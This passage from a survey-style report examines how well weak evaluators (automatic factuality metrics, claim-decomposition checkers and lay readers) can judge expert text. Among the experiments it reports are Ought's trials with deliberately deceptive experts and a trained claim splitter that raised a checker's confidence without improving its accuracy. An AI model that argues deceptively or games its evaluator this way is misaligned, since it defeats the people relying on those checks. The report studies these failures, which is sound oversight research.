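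Part of the trouble with XSUM was the labels, because workers agreed with one another less often than on CNN/DailyMail. XSUM's reference summaries were also made by removing each article's first sentence, so a fact such as someone's first name might not appear in the rest of the article. This confused workers, so Wang and colleagues put the sentence back before collecting judgments.

The metric also made many mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked 400 XSUM questions by hand and found that the question-answering model had answered 1.75% of them wrongly from the summary but 32.5% wrongly from the article, which is much longer and worded differently. In another 8% of cases, both answers were right but shared too few words for F1 to register the match.

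Wang and colleagues then changed one part of QAGS at a time, which bears directly on how capable the evaluator has to be.

| Version of QAGS | CNN/DailyMail | XSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5 | 17.5 |
| Smaller, weaker question-answering model | 55.2 | 20.7 |
| Stronger question-answering model | 51.4 | 18.1 |
| Question generator trained on Wikipedia instead of news | 51.5 | 15.3 |
| Weakest question generator | 47.9 | 16.4 |
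| Five questions instead of 20 | 41.6 | 15.6 |
| Answers must match exactly | 46.0 | 18.1 |

The smaller question-answering model did at least as well as the larger ones, although it scored clearly worse on a standard reading test. With so few summaries, differences of a few points may be due to chance, but there is no sign that models with better reading scores were better at evaluating summaries. Training the question generator on another kind of text made the metric only slightly worse. Asking more questions helped much more than using a larger answering model or changing the generator's training text, probably because averaging evens out the errors on individual questions.

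These results are encouraging for weak evaluators, within limits. Wikipedia and CNN articles are both written for the general public, so they differ much less from each other than news does from a cardiology report. The crowdworkers who supplied the labels were laypeople reading news. The experiment shows that a simple machine can partly reproduce a layperson's judgment of whether an article supports a sentence. It did not test whether the machine or the layperson would agree with a specialist about specialist text.

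### From FEQA to QAFactEval

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) introduced nearly the same method in the same year. It compares the answer found in the document with the summary phrase that had prompted the question. Durmus, He and Diab also found that summaries sharing fewer words with their source were more likely to be unfaithful, and their metric had its largest advantage over word-counting on these summaries.

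*QuestEval* (2021) added a second set of questions to detect omissions. These are written from the source and answered from the summary. If the summary has no answer to one of them, it has left something out. Not every omission matters, so the metric must also rank the questions. *QFS-Composer* (2026), a paper on summarization in languages with few digital resources, explains that a component called the Weighter weights each question by relevance.

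This would catch some of the omissions that an outsider misses, but only if the source includes the missing information and the weights are right. Given the medical record in the nitrofurantoin example, the metric could generate questions about the patient's creatinine level and her postcode, and find that the model's answer mentions neither. The Weighter would have to have learned some domain knowledge to give weight to the creatinine level and not the postcode.

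Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, compared different versions of each part of the procedure to find the best. They used a benchmark of six collections of summaries, mostly of news, on which a metric must classify each summary as entirely consistent with its source or not. Their best combination reached a balanced accuracy (50% is chance) of 77.8%, against 68.2% for QuestEval. The 14% improvement that the paper advertises is this gain in relative terms, and it amounts to 9.6 percentage points, or a rise in Youden's J from 0.36 to 0.56.

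Some parts mattered far more than others. On the data used for tuning, where the full metric scored 77.5%, the choices worked out as follows:

- **Answers to ask about.** Using only names, instead of all noun phrases, cut the score to 66.4%, because a typical summary contained just three names.
- **Questions.** Replacing the question generator with the one from QuestEval cut it to 67.0%. The best generator wrote clumsy questions of about 17 words that copied most of the summary's sentence, which made them easier to answer.
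- **Comparison.** F1 gave 71.7%. The best version used a model trained on 40,000 crowdworkers' ratings of how well two answers match.
- **Unanswerable questions.** The score fell to 67.4% without the two rules for these, which drop any question that the summary can't answer and give 0 to any that the source can't answer.
- **Question answering.** Swapping in other models, including a smaller one, gave between 75.7% and 77.4%.

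The last result seems to show that a weak model is good enough to pick out answers, but it doesn't show how well one can decide whether the source contains an answer at all. Fabbri and colleagues used the same large model throughout for that decision and varied only the models that picked out the answer. Judging that a text does *not* contain something is arguably the harder part of the job, and it made a considerable difference on this benchmark.

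The main alternatives to these metrics were entailment models, which predict directly whether one passage follows from another. The best scored 75.7%, only about two points below QAFactEval. Combining the two approaches and tuning the result on human-labelled examples brought the score to 79.5%, so each must catch some errors that the other misses.

### Finding the error

A score is more useful to a non-specialist if she can see which part of an answer caused it. Question-generation metrics seemed to show this because each question concerns one phrase, and Wang and colleagues presented this as one of QAGS's strengths. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) tested the claim on news summaries in which people had marked the individual words that were wrong.

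On every dataset, QuestEval and QAFactEval were worse at finding the errors in summaries than a trivial rule that flags any noun, number, adjective or pronoun that doesn't occur in the article. This was true even where the two metrics were better than the alternatives at judging whole summaries.

The main cause is that a question written from a faulty summary tends to contain the fault. Suppose a summary says that the writer has collected matchbox labels for the past 15 years, and the article mentions the labels but no length of time. To check the phrase "matchbox labels", the metric generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" A perfect reader would reply that the article doesn't say. The metric then marks "matchbox labels" as an error, although that phrase is correct. The summary still gets a low score, which it deserves because the article doesn't support the 15 years.

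For faulty summaries of BBC articles, 93% of QAFactEval's questions and 45% of QuestEval's repeated some invented content. QuestEval correctly accepted 56% of the sound phrases when the question repeated no invented content, but 30.5% when it did.

Shorter questions repeat fewer of the summary's errors but can be ambiguous. "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in a summary that mentions only Cambridgeshire, but several in an article that also mentions Norfolk and Lincolnshire. Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths for 150 summaries, and their questions located errors no better than automatically generated ones. Results improved only when the researchers picked the best question for each phrase in hindsight, which requires knowing where the errors are. About a quarter of the wrong words were outside names and noun phrases, so no question would have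 targeted them. The researchers concluded that developers should prefer entailment models.

Later evidence also counts against QuestEval. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) compared minimally corrected summaries with the originals, which people had marked as inconsistent. Correcting the errors did not meaningfully improve QuestEval's scores, so an evaluator could not have used them to tell whether a revision had fixed a problem.

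Writing the questions from the source partly solves the problem of inherited errors. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) does this for a person who has to decide whether to use a machine translation into a language she can't read. The system writes questions about the English original, so errors in the translation can't get into them. It then translates the foreign text back into English with separate software and answers the questions from both English versions. On COVID-19 texts with planted errors, the average F1 was 0.82 for misspellings and 0.50 for changes of meaning, so the system was reacting mostly to errors that matter.

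The difference was much smaller on biomedical translations with naturally occurring errors, where the average F1 was 0.74 for passages without errors and 0.69 for those with critical errors. Ki and colleagues also simulated a user who accepts or rejects each translation based on its score, taking professional translators' error labels as ground truth. The decisions were right 75.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best existing metric.

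Despite that gain, a user who followed the scores would probably have done only slightly better than the deference baseline of accepting every translation without reading the questions. Ki and colleagues also tried a cruder rule that rejects a translation only if more than five answers differ, and it was right 74.2% of the time. Their system wrote about 3.4 questions per passage, so this rule must have accepted nearly everything.

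### When comparing two answers takes knowledge

Even with perfect questions and perfect reading, the metric needs a way to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. For example, if a medical source gives a dose as "5 mg twice daily", a summary that says "10 mg daily" gives the same daily amount, while one that says "5 mg once daily" gives half.

| Answer from the summary | Words in common with "5 mg twice daily" | F1 |
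|---|---|---|
| 10 mg daily | mg, daily | 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 4) = 0.57 |
| 5 mg once daily | 5, mg, daily | 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.75 |

The wrong dose gets a higher mark than the correct one on this question. If the other 19 questions all match, the summary with the wrong dose scores 0.99 overall and the correct summary scores 0.98. Averaging smooths out the metric's mistakes, but it also hides a dangerous error among many harmless facts.

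A better comparison method could multiply two by five without domain knowledge, but other matches require it. "Paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" are names for the same drug, yet their F1 score is 0. "Metoprolol tartrate" and "metoprolol succinate" are forms of a heart drug that patients can't simply swap, yet their F1 score is 0.5. Even the dose example can require domain knowledge, because whether taking 10 mg at once is equivalent to taking 5 mg twice depends on the drug.

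The comparison model in QAFactEval learned from crowdworkers, so it probably handles everyday paraphrases much better than F1 does, but there is less reason to expect it to match equivalent drug names. One alternative is to ask yes/no questions, which makes comparing the answers trivial because they cannot differ merely in wording. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025), a language model writes such questions about a summary, and any question that gets "yes" from one text and "no" from the other counts as an inconsistency.

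But this only moves the difficulty to reading the source. To answer "Does the patient take 10 mg a day?" from a source that says "5 mg twice daily", the model has to multiply. To answer "Does the patient take acetaminophen?" from a source that says "paracetamol", it has to know that they are the same drug. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* checks the model's reliability by measuring how often its answers from the summary match the answers it wrote with the questions. This tests answering from the summary, which is the easier half of the task. In QAGS, the errors came overwhelmingly from reading the article.

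### Agreement with a source and truth

All these metrics measure *consistency*, meaning agreement with a given source. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of error. An *intrinsic* error contradicts the source, as when an article reports an earthquake in northern Italy and the summary puts it in central Italy. An *extrinsic* error adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a death toll that the article never gives. The metrics the paper surveyed did not separate the two.

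Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, follow the strict definition and count additions as inconsistent even when they are true. In their example, an article says that a woman fell from Peveril Point. A summary saying that she fell from a cliff would be inconsistent, even if Peveril Point is a cliff, because the article doesn't say so. They had to edit about 90% of the XSUM summaries that their benchmark labels consistent, because the originals usually contained true information that was missing from the article.

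Consistency checks can also pass wrong answers, because an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated guideline will get full marks. The check is only as reliable as its source, and choosing a good source may take a specialist.

The strict standard does little harm when applied to news summaries, which don't need to add anything to their sources, but explaining specialist work well often requires added material. For *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) collected 200 summaries of medical reviews that the reviews' authors had written for the public. People with biomedical training classified 44% of the sentences as explanations, such as definitions or background. About two-thirds of those explanations had no counterpart in the scientific abstract. A metric that checks summaries only against the abstract would therefore penalize much of what makes them useful.

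To measure the loss in accuracy, You and Guo had GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, produce a false version of every summary. They then calculated the AUC, which is how often a metric scores a true summary higher than a false one, where 50% is chance. Using only the abstract as its source, their question-generation metric reached 94.8% on sentences that restated the abstract in simpler words, but only 72.7% on explanations.

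They then let the metric also search medical textbooks and a clinical reference work, and the figure for explanations rose to 81.0%. Adding sources provides some of what a specialist would know from memory, but it also introduces new errors, because the search can return irrelevant passages and the question-answering model may answer from one of them.

| Metric | True and false versions of the 200 summaries | Explanations only |
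|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 70.1% | (not given) |
| QAFactEval | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| PlainQAFact | 96.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 99.2% | 88.7% |

The last column covers sentences that human annotators had classified as explanations, whereas the 81.0% relied on an automatic classifier. With the textbooks, PlainQAFact did no better than QAFactEval on whole summaries, and its lead on explanations narrowly missed statistical significance. Scoring single sentences instead of whole summaries helped much more than the textbooks did, raising PlainQAFact's AUC from 84.7% to 96.4%.

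Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. You and Guo also tested the metrics on seven language models' summaries of scientific articles. PlainQAFact scored 66.1%, against 81.6% for QAFactEval and 86.4% for QuestEval, which had been far behind on the other test. This ranking is unreliable because the sample contained just 33 faulty summaries and its labels counted any sentence traceable to the article as correct. Still, the 96.4% may not carry over to the mistakes that models actually make.

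GPT-4o performed best on the first test without using generated questions. It had also written the false versions, which may have made them easier for it to recognize. Ramprasad and Wallace likewise found that asking a smaller model of the same family directly for a rating was the most robust method they tried. Adding empty phrases to a summary raised the scores from many of the specialized metrics but hardly changed this model's ratings.

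A language model of this kind has domain knowledge, though, and doesn't always set it aside. Ramprasad and Wallace gave the model Wikipedia articles in which true statements had been replaced with false ones. The model was supposed to rate agreement with the altered article, but in 3.1% of cases it preferred a true summary that the article didn't support to a false one that it did. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in 0.2% of cases. This may be an advantage for a user who wants the truth, but it makes the success of such a judge poor evidence of what an evaluator without the relevant knowledge could achieve.

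### Legal and scientific documents

Most tests so far have used short texts. Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) observed in *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* that work on better metrics had dealt entirely with short documents, often news, whereas long documents tend to be specialist ones such as scientific papers. A court judgment may be too long for a metric to process at once, so the relevant passages must be selected first, which adds another step that can fail.

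The closest evidence on legal text is for related metrics that don't generate their own questions. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six of them on summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments, computer science papers and science fiction stories. They used GPT-4o to reword each summary without changing its meaning, so a sound metric should have given both versions the same score.

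None of the six metrics was fully stable, and several did worst on the legal judgments. One metric's scores for legal summaries fell under almost every kind of rewording, though its scores on the other texts stayed fairly steady. Another's dropped sharply when a legal summary was paraphrased or shortened. UniEval, which asks a trained model fixed yes/no questions about a summary, had trouble on all three kinds of text with sentences reworded with a negative to say the same thing.

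Mujahid and colleagues also found that the scores became less reliable for sentences that resembled many parts of the source. Matching a short answer to a single passage works best when the sentence draws on only one passage, as a sentence stating a date does. A sentence stating what a court decided overall may draw on dozens, and readers who rely on a summary of a judgment usually care more about the overall decision than about details such as dates.

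## Judging claims and argument steps one at a time

A conclusion that draws on dozens of passages is hard to check against its source. An alternative is to write out the argument for it and have someone check each step without having to follow the rest. Ought, which Stuhlmüller founded, tried this with people in 2019 and 2020. Developers have since built automatic versions, in which a language model splits a text into short claims and checks them one by one.

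### Trees that grew too large

Ought began by dividing up the work of answering questions. Participants broke a hard question into easier ones, passed these to other people and combined the results. In March 2019 the team switched to dividing up the work of evaluating answers. Experts now answered the whole question, and participants only decided which of two answers was better.

The team had several reasons. If experts can already answer a question well, nobody needs to rebuild their answer from small pieces. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Dividing up the work of producing answers had also taken enormous numbers of subtasks. Finally, a verdict on two answers can serve as a reward signal in training, whereas a system can't learn from an example of good work how bad its own departures from it are.

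In the experiments with music reviews, judges could read at most 650 characters, and each could ask the honest expert and the deceptive one up to six questions. Both experts answered every question, and for each question a new judge had to decide which answer was honest and could also ask up to six questions. A branch of questioning ended only when a judge chose an answer without asking a question. If every judge asked all six, three further rounds would take 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 judgments.

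One such tree ran for more than two months without reaching a verdict. In that time it grew to 42 subquestions, and 22 participants worked on 195 assignments. Ought had hoped participants would discover good questioning strategies by playing, but many of their strategies suited only the rules of this game and this kind of text. Even skilled participants made avoidable mistakes, so the team decided that several people should judge each question. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown that the method works reliably.

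To keep the trees small, the team first had the two experts agree on a single branch to pursue, much as in debate. For its next experiment, the team fixed the size of each tree in advance.

### Arguments about film reviews

Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) used reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. Each trial went as follows:

1. An expert read a whole review and wrote either a true or a false claim about it, and had to be at least 90% sure which it was.
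2. The same expert argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, by listing subclaims and supporting each with short quotations from the review.
3. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose quotations that undermined each step.
4. Judges who had not read the review saw one step each and gave a probability. Some saw a subclaim with the quotations for and against it. Others saw the main claim, assumed that all the subclaims were true, and estimated how likely the main claim then was.
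5. The team accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 of these *claim trees*, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. A full tree had 4.2 steps on average, and about seven or eight people judged each step. For comparison, other judges saw the main claim with no evidence, or with quotations but no subclaims.

Judges without evidence were guessing. Their median probability was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims first collected correctly. With full trees, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, for a precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.42 and an accuracy of 0.69.

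These figures are flattering, because the team chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. The best rule took the 1st percentile of the probabilities for each step, which is practically the lowest one, and rejected the claim if this fell below 23% for any step. One firm sceptic could therefore veto a claim. Other rules did much worse:

| Rule that every step had to satisfy | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
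|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile above 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile above 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The last rule was barely more accurate than rejecting every claim, which would have been right 51% of the time. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe the claims. The average probability they gave was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert considered the claim false. The averages therefore separated true claims from false ones poorly, and most of the useful information came from the few strongly sceptical judges.

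However, a rule that depends on the most sceptical judge is fragile. The lowest of 20 probabilities tends to be lower than the lowest of four, so the same 23% threshold would reject more claims if more people judged each step. Fitting the rule to so few trees can also make it look accurate by chance. For the judges who had seen no evidence, the team found a rule with perfect precision, but it accepted only two claims.

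The experiment did not show that splitting an argument helps. Judges who saw the main claim with quotations, but no subclaims, reached a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.36 and an accuracy of 0.65 under the rule that worked best for their group. Ought could not tell whether this differed from the result for full trees, and some judges of full trees had more text to read. The results do suggest that judges do better with evidence than without it.

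The conditions also favoured the method. The same employee wrote both the claim and the tree, and was told to choose claims that a tree of this size could support. As with the music reviews, the judges lacked only the text.

### What the judges missed

To study the mistakes, the team used the rule in the third row of the table, under which nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. One of the false claims was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the whole world although China had banned the film. Its tree, slightly simplified, had four subclaims:

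- The reviewer stresses what the film says politically about Chinese history.
- The reviewer stresses the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes a politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

All four subclaims can be true even if the main claim is false. The reviewer was pleased that the film's *artistic* treatment of history was reaching people, and no subclaim connects the excitement to the political statement. Judges overlooked this gap. The second expert could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and no sentence in the review states what the argument lacks.

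Of the nine false claims that passed, eight had missing evidence that judges overlooked, and eight had individual steps that were too complex. So an outsider can miss an omission even within a single small step, where the text contains everything she needs to judge it, because she has to notice that four relevant statements together don't establish the conclusion.

Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The full review showed that the characters were immature adults, but the quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. The context needed to refute it was scattered across a text that might be as long as 5,000 characters, while a rebuttal was limited to 200.

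Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12 rejections of true claims. In six cases the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. For example, a review may spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without ever calling it that, and no short quotation conveys their combined effect. Requiring every step to pass also causes some true claims to be rejected, as expected from the earlier arithmetic on step errors.

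Ought expected larger trees to help and hoped that people would eventually spot-check specialists' arguments in fields they knew nothing about. Because errors at each step add up, that could work only if each step also became much easier to judge.

### Splitting a text into claims

The automatic version needs no expert to write an argument. It usually has four stages:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims, a step known as *claim decomposition*.
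2. A search finds passages relevant to each claim.
3. Another model, the checker, decides whether the passages support the claim.
4. A rule combines the verdicts.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made this approach popular. They call each short claim an *atomic fact*, meaning a sentence that conveys one piece of information. The score of a response is

supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts,

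and a model's score is the average over the questions it agrees to answer. Min and colleagues wanted units smaller than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

In the FActScore study, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and paid freelancers checked every fact against Wikipedia. Each system's score was the average share of facts that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 72%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. An automatic version of the procedure estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2%. Its verdicts on individual facts may have been less accurate, since opposite errors can cancel out in the overall score.

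Later systems follow the same plan. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a 2024 system that runs a Google search for each fact. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, keeps the original's three assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself.

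Min and colleagues chose biographies because these assumptions hold fairly well for them. Specialist advice can violate all three, since two guidelines may disagree, doctors may dispute what a trial supports, and a wrong dose matters more than a wrong publication date. Even with biographies, the researchers found difficulties when they examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI that the freelancers had marked as unsupported. Of these, 23% were errors that a reader could find only by reading a whole page and noticing that it never mentioned the fact, 17% were subjective statements, and 10% were mistakes by the freelancers.

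Like QAGS, the score does not measure omissions, and padding can raise it. A response with three true facts and two false ones scores 60%. If it also includes 15 truisms, such as "1905 is a year", it scores 90%.

The rule for combining claim scores into a single verdict on a whole text matters as much as it did for the claim trees. The strictest rule accepts a text only if every claim passes. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) uses a softer rule, which accepts a text if the harmonic mean of the checker's scores (the number of claims divided by the sum of 1 ÷ score) is above 0.5. Suppose one false claim scores 0.2 and all the others score 0.9. A text with four claims gets 0.48 and fails, but a text with ten gets 0.67 and passes with the same error in it.

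### Whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate

Splitting a text into individual claims or argument steps can show a reader which part is wrong. It might also make the verdict on the whole text more accurate, but studies disagree. Most of the gains in accuracy occur when the checker is weak or when the text contains several facts that each need separate evidence. A strong checker that already has the right evidence gains little accuracy and often loses some.

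*MiniCheck* (2024) tested splitting sentences into separate facts, using sentences from news summaries, dialogue, answers to search queries and other sources, with the relevant document supplied. One sentence said that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. Splitting it into four facts isolates one clear error, because the expert in the source agreed that weather was beyond the airlines' control and disputed only the claim about labour.

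Yet splitting hardly changed the overall results. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the cost of running it about doubled. Changes for seven smaller, specialised checkers ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. One explanation is that GPT-4 already checks each fact when it reads a whole sentence. The best small checker, which *MiniCheck* trained to do the same, lost 1.4 points.

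Splitting was also not the main obstacle on specialist questions. On the part of the benchmark made up of AI-written answers to experts' questions, all 18 checkers scored between 52% and 60% without splitting (chance is 50%).

Hu and colleagues compared splitting methods and checkers in a harder setting, where the system also had to find the evidence. In the table, FActScore's method splits a text as finely as possible, while VeriScore's extracts fewer claims and keeps only verifiable ones. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent.

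| Text | Checker | Unsplit | VeriScore's method | FActScore's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

They conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and harm strong ones, because simpler claims are easier to judge but each extra claim adds a chance of a bad split or a bad search. The Wikipedia results fit this well. On the ChatGPT answers, how finely the text was split mattered at least as much as the checker's strength, since GPT-4o-mini gained two points with one method and lost more than seven with the other.

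If the pattern holds, it is moderately encouraging for evaluators without domain knowledge, who are weak by definition. But the gains are small. Even with the best way of splitting claims, AlignScore scored 23 points lower than MiniCheck did on the same claims unsplit.

Work on numerical claims shows a similar reversal. *QuanTemp* (2024), which introduced a collection of such claims, reported that splitting them improved *macro-F1* by 31.6%, although some were split into too many pieces and others into too few. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, where F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). This F1 is different from the word-matching score in the previous section.

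A year later, *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) found no such benefit on the same collection. A language model wrote ten separate lines of reasoning about each claim, and a second model, trained for the purpose, picked the best. Adding sub-questions lowered macro-F1 from 53.2 to 51.8. Some sub-questions distracted the model with side issues. The ten lines of reasoning also already covered different aspects of the claim, so the sub-questions had less to add.

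### Bad splits and better ones

Hu and colleagues examined cases where the checker judged the whole text correctly but made a mistake once the text was split into claims. They found four kinds of fault: the split left out context, made a claim ambiguous, broke simple facts into redundant pieces, or changed the meaning. According to one text, the success of a Russian fighter jet would depend on several factors, including how it performed in combat. FActScore's method produced the claim "Another factor is its ability to meet the needs of the Russian military", which omits what it is a factor in. VeriScore's method dropped the sentence.

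Hu and colleagues had a language model look for such faults and revise the split, which raised FActScore's result on the ChatGPT answers from 57.9% to 67.0% with GPT-4o-mini as the checker. The new result was less than two points better than the result without splitting.

Tran and colleagues use fixed rules for much of this repair. For example, if "Einstein published the theory and received the Nobel Prize" is split into two claims and the second begins with "He", their system replaces "He" with "Einstein". The rules removed between 47% and 100% of the claims that still combined several statements, depending on the model and the texts. Tran and colleagues also prove that a language model can introduce new faults when repairing its own split, so they allow only one attempt. Hu and colleagues' repair test produced only a small net gain, which suggests that a cleaner split does not guarantee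 a better verdict.

Others have tried to adjust how finely claims are split to suit the checker. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measured the size of a claim as log₂ of the number of facts in it. Each checker was most confident at a different size. One did best with single facts, another with four at a time. Lu and colleagues then trained a small model to decide whether to split each claim further, rewarding it whenever the checker became more confident.

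The checker's confidence rose by an average of 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. Its accuracy rose by 0.12 on longer claims from PerplexityAI but did not improve on claims from ChatGPT, so the small model had sometimes learned to make the checker more confident without making it more accurate.

Even the 0.12 may overstate the benefit. On four-fact claims from ChatGPT, one checker scored 83.5% with each of the four rival splitting methods, almost certainly because it was rejecting every claim. On the PerplexityAI claims, the same checker scored at most 39.2% with those methods and 46.4% with the new one. If the 39.2% also comes from rejecting every claim, accepting every claim would have scored 60.8%, which is higher than the new method's score.

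Tests on other texts point to the same weakness. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, ran Lu and colleagues' method on long answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The method barely split the answers, and the checker then accepted 93.7% of the sound ones and 92% of the faulty ones. Youden's J was about 0.02, barely above the 0 that would result from accepting every answer.

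Magomere and colleagues' splitter is trained with rewards for correct formatting, the checker's accuracy and the quality of the claims. It averaged a macro-F1 of 71.8 over six tests, compared with 65.5 to 69.8 for earlier splitters. When trained without the reward for claim quality, it produced fewer, larger claims and did worse on the ChatGPT answers than it did with no training.

The comparison shows that this splitter is better than others, but it doesn't include unsplit texts. The splitter's balanced accuracy was 56.4% on the ChatGPT answers and 55.5% on the Bing answers. Hu and colleagues had reached 56.8% on the ChatGPT answers with the same checker and no splitting, in a similar but not identical set-up. The high scores, from 73% to 82%, were all on biographies, and the splitter was trained on biographies from the same collection.

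### Evidence for each part

Splitting could also help with finding evidence. A search for a sentence with three facts may find passages about only one of them, while a separate search for each fact can find passages about all three. *MiniCheck* notes that splitting may still be necessary for finding evidence even where it doesn't improve the check itself.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested how evidence affects claim verification. They collected 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events and split them into 1,169 parts. Three doctoral students read the related news articles, marked the sentences relevant to each part, and labelled the part true, false or unverified. A language model then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false, with different amounts of this help.

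| What the model received | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| The parts, with all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| The parts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| The parts, all the evidence repeated, and the students' verdicts | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| The parts, each with its own evidence, and the students' verdicts | 0.627 | 0.656 |

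Splitting claims into parts raised macro-F1 by 0.06 when each part came with both its own evidence and the students' verdict. When each part came with only its own evidence, macro-F1 was slightly lower than without splitting, although balanced accuracy was slightly higher. On two other collections, the model got the parts with all the evidence repeated and no verdicts. Splitting made no clear difference on the health claims and lowered macro-F1 on the general claims from 0.755 to 0.688.

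In practice, a checker has to supply the verdicts. When a model's own verdicts replaced the students', macro-F1 on a smaller test set was 0.596 with separate evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. Balanced accuracy with repeated evidence was 44%, worse than guessing. Errors in judging the parts hurt the results far more when the model had no targeted evidence to weigh them against.

Akhter and colleagues argue that a checker should return "unverified" when in doubt rather than risk a wrong verdict. This is plausible, but their results don't settle it. A more cautious checker, which withheld judgment on 35% of the parts instead of 16%, led to a macro-F1 of 0.584 with separate evidence, and the results varied widely between runs.

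Even when given the students' verdict on every part and the relevant sentences, the model reached a balanced accuracy of only 66% on the whole rumours. The news articles dated from within two days of each event, so some may not have settled the matter. Still, the result suggests that judging a whole claim is hard even after its parts have been judged, as it was for the judges who accepted four true subclaims about a Chinese film as proof of a false conclusion.

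The students could choose the evidence because news articles are written for general readers. In a specialist field, choosing the evidence can require knowledge the evaluator lacks, as with the kidney values in the nitrofurantoin patient's record.

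## Non-experts checking a single expert-level answer

Outside experiments, people usually have to decide whether to believe a specialist's answer without anyone splitting it into claims or picking out the relevant evidence for them. Researchers have tested how well laypeople do this by reading alone, and how much it helps to give them a checklist, a model to question or time to search the web.

### Reading the answer and nothing else

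*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 150 medical questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public. GPT-3 answered the same questions, and four physicians rated its answers for accuracy. Then 96 members of the public read a selection of answers without being told the source. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, along with 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers.

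The readers had a Youden's J of 0.08 (0.95 − 0.87) with the physicians' marks as ground truth, barely better than accepting everything. They also said they would follow the low-accuracy advice almost as readily as the high-accuracy advice (3.85 against 4.00 on a five-point scale).

However, the physicians' marks are an unreliable standard. Three marks of "maybe" were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group, even if no physician called it wrong. These physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a separate comparison, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers below doctors' answers, while those who didn't rated the two about equally. Some "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been better than their label, and the readers may have been less gullible than the results suggest.

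Readers may have preferred the AI answers partly because they found the doctors' replies harder to understand. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, adds that doctors on such forums are usually volunteers and may not give their most thorough answers.

Readers also judge advice by whether it sounds right. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg had 1,502 US adults rate advice in invented conversations, including one about cholesterol and one about chest pain. Some read advice that fit common expectations, such as seeking emergency care at once. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely. Participants found the surprising advice less credible, especially in the chest-pain case. Judging advice this way does the most harm when the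 right answer isn't the one a layperson would expect, which is also when a specialist is most useful.

### A list of things to look for

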